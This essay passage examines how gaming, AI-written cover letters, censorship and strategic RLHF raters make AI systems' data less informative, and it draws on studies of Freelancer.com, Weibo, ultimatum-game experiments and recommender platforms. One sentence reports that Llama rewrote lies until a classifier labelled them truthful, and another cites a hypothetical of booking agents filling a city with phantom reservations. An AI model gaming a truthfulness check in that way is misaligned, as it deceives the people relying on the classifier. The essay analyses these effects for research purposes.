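Every inference relies on a link between a cue and a trait, but some links are much harder to break than others. A more accurate system may rely on a cue so close to the trait that the easiest way to change the cue is to improve the trait itself. It may also combine thousands of weak cues that nobody can change all at once. Either would make the system harder to game, but accuracy on old data doesn't guarantee that it is, as battery levels in the Kenyan phone study showed.

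Accuracy usually gives people more reason to change a cue, because institutions use good predictors for more decisions and give them more weight. In the insurer's case, doubling the weight on step counts doubled the gaming. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster people, organisations and other software adapt and make those patterns obsolete. It expects sharper shifts as systems become more capable. The paper does not measure this effect, and its opening example, in which restaurant-booking systems fill San Francisco with phantom reservations, is imaginary. Accuracy at detecting fakes can also reduce gaming. In Couto and colleagues' loan market, applicants stopped faking once lenders could spot fakes.

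The premise about knowledge is too strong. People need to understand a system to game it well, but not to spoil its data. Job applicants who tried to sound analytical for an AI, for example, were following a stereotype. If a system becomes more accurate by becoming more complicated, people may game it skilfully less often but clumsily just as often. Language models could also search for ways to game a system on people's behalf, as Llama did when it rewrote lies until a classifier labelled them truthful.

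Unequal ability to game a cue destroys information when the cue would be informative without gaming, as with step counts. Other cues are informative only because some people find them harder to produce. Suppose a tailored job application takes a good programmer two minutes to write and a poor one ten, and both would spend up to five minutes for a chance at the job. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can tell them apart. If both get a button that writes the application in a second, the employer no longer can. It would be more accurate to say that gaming destroys information when the people who find a cue easy to produce are not reliably the people with the trait. The accuracy of the employer's system has little effect on who finds the cue easy, because the button may come from a company that has nothing to do with hiring.

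Whether changed behaviour misleads the next system depends on what else the institution can observe. A lender eventually sees who repaid, so it can discover that a cue has stopped working. *Preference learning* trains a system on human choices or ratings so that it does what people want. It often has no such check because success is judged by the same ratings, and a model that fits distorted ratings more closely reproduces more of the distortion.

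### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Some of the most direct measurements of lost information come from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short remote jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. Each application contained a price and a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. A language model scored how well each proposal responded to the job post, from 0 to 18, and proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from another application lost most of their credit. The paper estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

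The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |
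| Rise in that chance when a worker spends twice as long applying, other things equal | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value a tailored cover letter, because it usually came from someone who had spent longer on the application, and such people were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, effort still predicted good work about as well, but employers couldn't see effort directly and could no longer infer it from the letters. Letters written with the website's own AI tool had an average tailoring score of 11.88, and those that took longer to submit scored lower.

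The letters' scores became more varied, so a company that checked only the variety of its data would have missed the problem.

The comparison is limited because only people who got a job received a rating, and the later figures on job success come from just 1,659 of them. Those figures still make an effect as large as the earlier 1.7 points very unlikely. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and other things may have changed too. For example, AI coding tools might have helped weak programmers finish their jobs, leaving less difference in quality for a letter to predict. But effort would then probably have become a worse predictor too, and it hardly did.

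To isolate the effect of losing the letters, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market from the earlier data and simulated hiring without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Better workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers knew little besides price. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Wages fell by 5%, which slightly more than compensated employers for the weaker hires. An institution can therefore lose a lot of information about individuals and be only slightly worse off overall. The simulation removes the letters' influence entirely, whereas real employers still gave tailored letters some weight in 2024.

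In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs to study a writing tool that the website launched in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive plans. Using the tool raised a cover letter's overlap with the wording of the job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and the gain was largest for workers who had previously tailored their letters least.

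The tool wrote only 16.8% of letters after its launch, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the launch, but that would also be an effect of letters becoming easier to write.

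Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay, though they call this result preliminary. Their finding is compatible with the simulation, in which employers filled only 1.5% fewer jobs but hired different people. Reputation is a poor substitute for an informative letter. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

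All of this loss can occur without anyone evading or deceiving a system. Letters become less informative whether a worker uses the button to save time or to seem more careful than he is. The insurer's remedy doesn't work here either, because giving letters less weight doesn't make them harder to write.

### What censors can't learn

Censorship gives people much stronger reasons to adapt than a small coding job does. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression creates an "authoritarian data problem", in which people hide their views to stay safe and the state's software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Yang reports that software censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises.

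*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes the experiment, in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a censored Chinese social network, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Training on more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly. Farrell gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the effect is unclear from his account.

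Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, for the same reason that a larger sample didn't help the analyst who counted opinions on a watched platform. Suppose 2,000 out of every 100,000 posts would bluntly criticise the government if this were safe. Under censorship, only 100 criticise it at all, and they do so cautiously. A million posts therefore give the software 1,000 examples of cautious criticism and no blunt ones. If a crisis makes people speak openly, the software has to process blunt criticism for the first time just when the government most wants to suppress it.

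Evasion causes this signal loss, because people hold back or disguise their words to avoid punishment. The state's deletions are less of an obstacle, since a platform can keep copies of deleted posts for training but has no record of what people chose not to write.

Foreign data can fill only part of the gap. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) points out that people on Western platforms write differently from people using coded language on Weibo, and that human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors get fewer examples of coded language. But Yang's result suggests that plain posts help censors too, by showing them what people would say if they weren't afraid.

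The problem may be smaller now than when Yang ran his experiment. Current language models have usually learned from a lot of uncensored text, the kind of data that helped in his test. Censors also don't need many examples once they know what to block. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality. Law recounts that a user of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about it that never arrived.

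In *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data can't solve the problem. His experiment supports this when the additional data come from the same frightened population, but his Twitter result shows that data from elsewhere can help. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, warns that data shaped by censorship and propaganda can also influence AI developed in democracies.

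### Playing fair because an AI is learning

People who want a system to learn well may also change their behaviour. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so someone who refuses $2 gives up that money to punish an unfair offer.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play this game in five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. They told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play. Those participants refused unfair offers more often than the others did, although refusing cost them money.

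Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* describes how the researchers tested possible explanations. Participants refused more often even when other people were going to face the AI, which counts against the explanation that they were training a fair opponent for themselves. The effect also remained without the small on-screen webcam icon that marked the training condition and might have made participants feel watched. When participants came back two or three days later, they kept refusing more often, even though the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI.

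Whether this makes the data worse depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose 60% of people would normally accept $2, but only 45% do when they are training an AI. An AI trained on the second figure will predict too many refusals, but that figure may be more useful if the aim is to learn what people consider fair. Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully while training a self-driving car. The car might learn to drive perfectly but be less safe in a city where everyone else hurries through yellow lights.

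The lasting change makes this harder to judge. If participants became less willing to accept unfair offers, the training data matched their later behaviour, and the trait had changed along with the cue. But a few days is too short to show that the change is permanent. The researchers also didn't ask about motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

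These experiments show that people can shift training data without evading the system or using automated writing, but not how large the shift would be for someone who rates hundreds of chatbot answers as a job.

### One dishonest rater

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, raters choose between pairs of answers. Software estimates from their choices how much they value different kinds of answer, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with a high estimated value. This gives a rater whose preferences differ from everyone else's a reason to misreport them.

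Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method *strategyproof* if no rater can expect to get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. They prove that two recent methods are not strategyproof. Under one of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, they show that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

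The proof uses a rater who strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care about a feature that nobody, including him, values. If the answers he likes happen to contain more footnotes, for instance, he can claim to value footnotes. The other raters don't care about footnotes, so their ratings do little to offset his.

Fully protecting against such lies can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form they use, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, the first kind of rule ignores nine of them, and the second may exclude the answer that all ten like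 best.

Their compromise uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. Suppose five raters want brevity to have a weight of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both the mean and the median are 4. If the last rater claims to want 60, the mean rises to 14.8, but the median stays at 4. Under further assumptions about the answers the system can choose from, raters gain little from lying, and the gain shrinks as each of them rates more examples.

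The worst-case result is a good reason to test how much influence one rater has, but it is a poor forecast of what raters will do. It proves that a disastrous combination of preferences exists without showing that such combinations are common. The rater also has to work out which exaggeration will help him, and most people in Ebrahimi and colleagues' survey failed at a much simpler task even when shown the weights. A paid rater who doesn't care how the chatbot turns out has no reason to try. The model also assumes that raters' preferences are a weighted sum of known features, which simplifies how people judge an essay or a joke.

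The result matters more when a few raters have a lot of influence and care about the outcome, as when campaign volunteers rate answers about their own candidate. A developer could look for raters who disagree with everyone else, but this would also pick out honest raters who are in a minority.

### When adaptation helps a system

People can also mislead a system in a way that helps it serve them. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, gives the example of a film service that recognises only three types of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. Suppose a woman likes four out of five horror films and one out of five comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classes her as the third type and makes her feed half horror and half comedy, so she likes 50% of what it shows her. If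 she instead ignores the comedies she likes, the service shows her only horror, and she likes 80% of it.

If she ignores the comedies, even those she likes, the service treats her as a horror fan. Her feed becomes 99% horror, and she likes almost 80% of it. The service benefits too, because it gets more clicks. Her clicks misrepresent her taste, but they get her a better feed than honest clicks would, because the service can't represent someone who mostly likes horror.

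Cen and colleagues prove that this kind of behaviour never harms a platform whose interests match the user's exactly, and that the same holds in some cases where their interests match only partly. The punk fan in the music-player experiment was behaving this way.

The benefit can disappear when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose the film service removes most of its horror films to show less violence. In its records the woman never clicks on comedies, so it expects to lose nearly all her clicks, but she would start clicking on the comedies she had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues prove that even a tiny change of algorithm can make such a prediction almost as wrong as possible, even if the platform has a very detailed model of its users. This is another worst case, with preferences chosen to make the prediction fail. Old data remain a good guide if users simply click on what they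 like.

The paper also proves that a more detailed model can leave the platform worse off than a cruder one. The service might add a fourth type of user that fits the woman's selective clicks more closely but gets a feed she dislikes. She would then have to click differently to avoid that feed. The extra detail helps the platform predict her clicks but not necessarily understand her taste.

All these results assume that users know exactly how the platform works, but the practical advice doesn't depend on that. Cen and colleagues recommend giving people less reason to plan their clicks, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or a way to give direct feedback. If the woman could tell the service that she wants mostly horror, she wouldn't have to hide her taste for the occasional comedy.

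Some cues also stay informative because people can't easily control them or can produce them only with effort. Writers avoided "delve" but not "is" and "are", and credit scores still rank borrowers after years of advice on how to raise a score. On Freelancer.com, effort may still show in letters that begin as AI drafts. Cui and colleagues found that a worker who spent one standard deviation longer editing the draft had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Employers couldn't see the editing time, so the editing may have improved the letters, but workers may also have edited more for jobs that suited them.

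### Telling signal loss from other changes

A cue can change without losing information. If a city builds better pavements and everyone walks more, step counts rise but may predict health as well as before. The table lists what to look for.

| Cause of the change | Whose behaviour changes | Does the trait change? | Does the cue still predict the trait? | If the institution stops using the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
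| Gaming | People judged by the cue | No | Less well, if some people game more than others | Most people stop gaming |
| Cheap automated writing | Anyone with the tool | No | Less well, if effort made the cue informative | People may keep using the tool |
| Improvement | People judged by the cue | Yes | Usually | The improvement may last |
| Outside events | Also people not judged by the cue | Possibly | Possibly | No effect |

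To separate these causes, a researcher needs a comparison group that the system doesn't judge and a measure of the trait that people have no reason or ability to fake, taken before and after the system came into use. She then has to check whether the cue still distinguishes people with the trait from people without it, because the cue's average level doesn't show this.

Few studies have all of this. Galdin and Silbert could compare letters with later job ratings, but every worker on the website was affected at once. Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without the tool to see how it changed their letters, but they estimated the fall in the letters' value by comparing the whole market before and after the tool was introduced. The Kenyan phone study came closer, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the rule and had measured people's incomes separately.

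Preference learning is harder to test because developers rarely have a separate measure of what people want. They could compare the choices raters make during training with those the same people make when no AI is learning from them. But Treiman and colleagues' participants carried their new habits into the later session, so developers would need to record people's ordinary choices before training begins.
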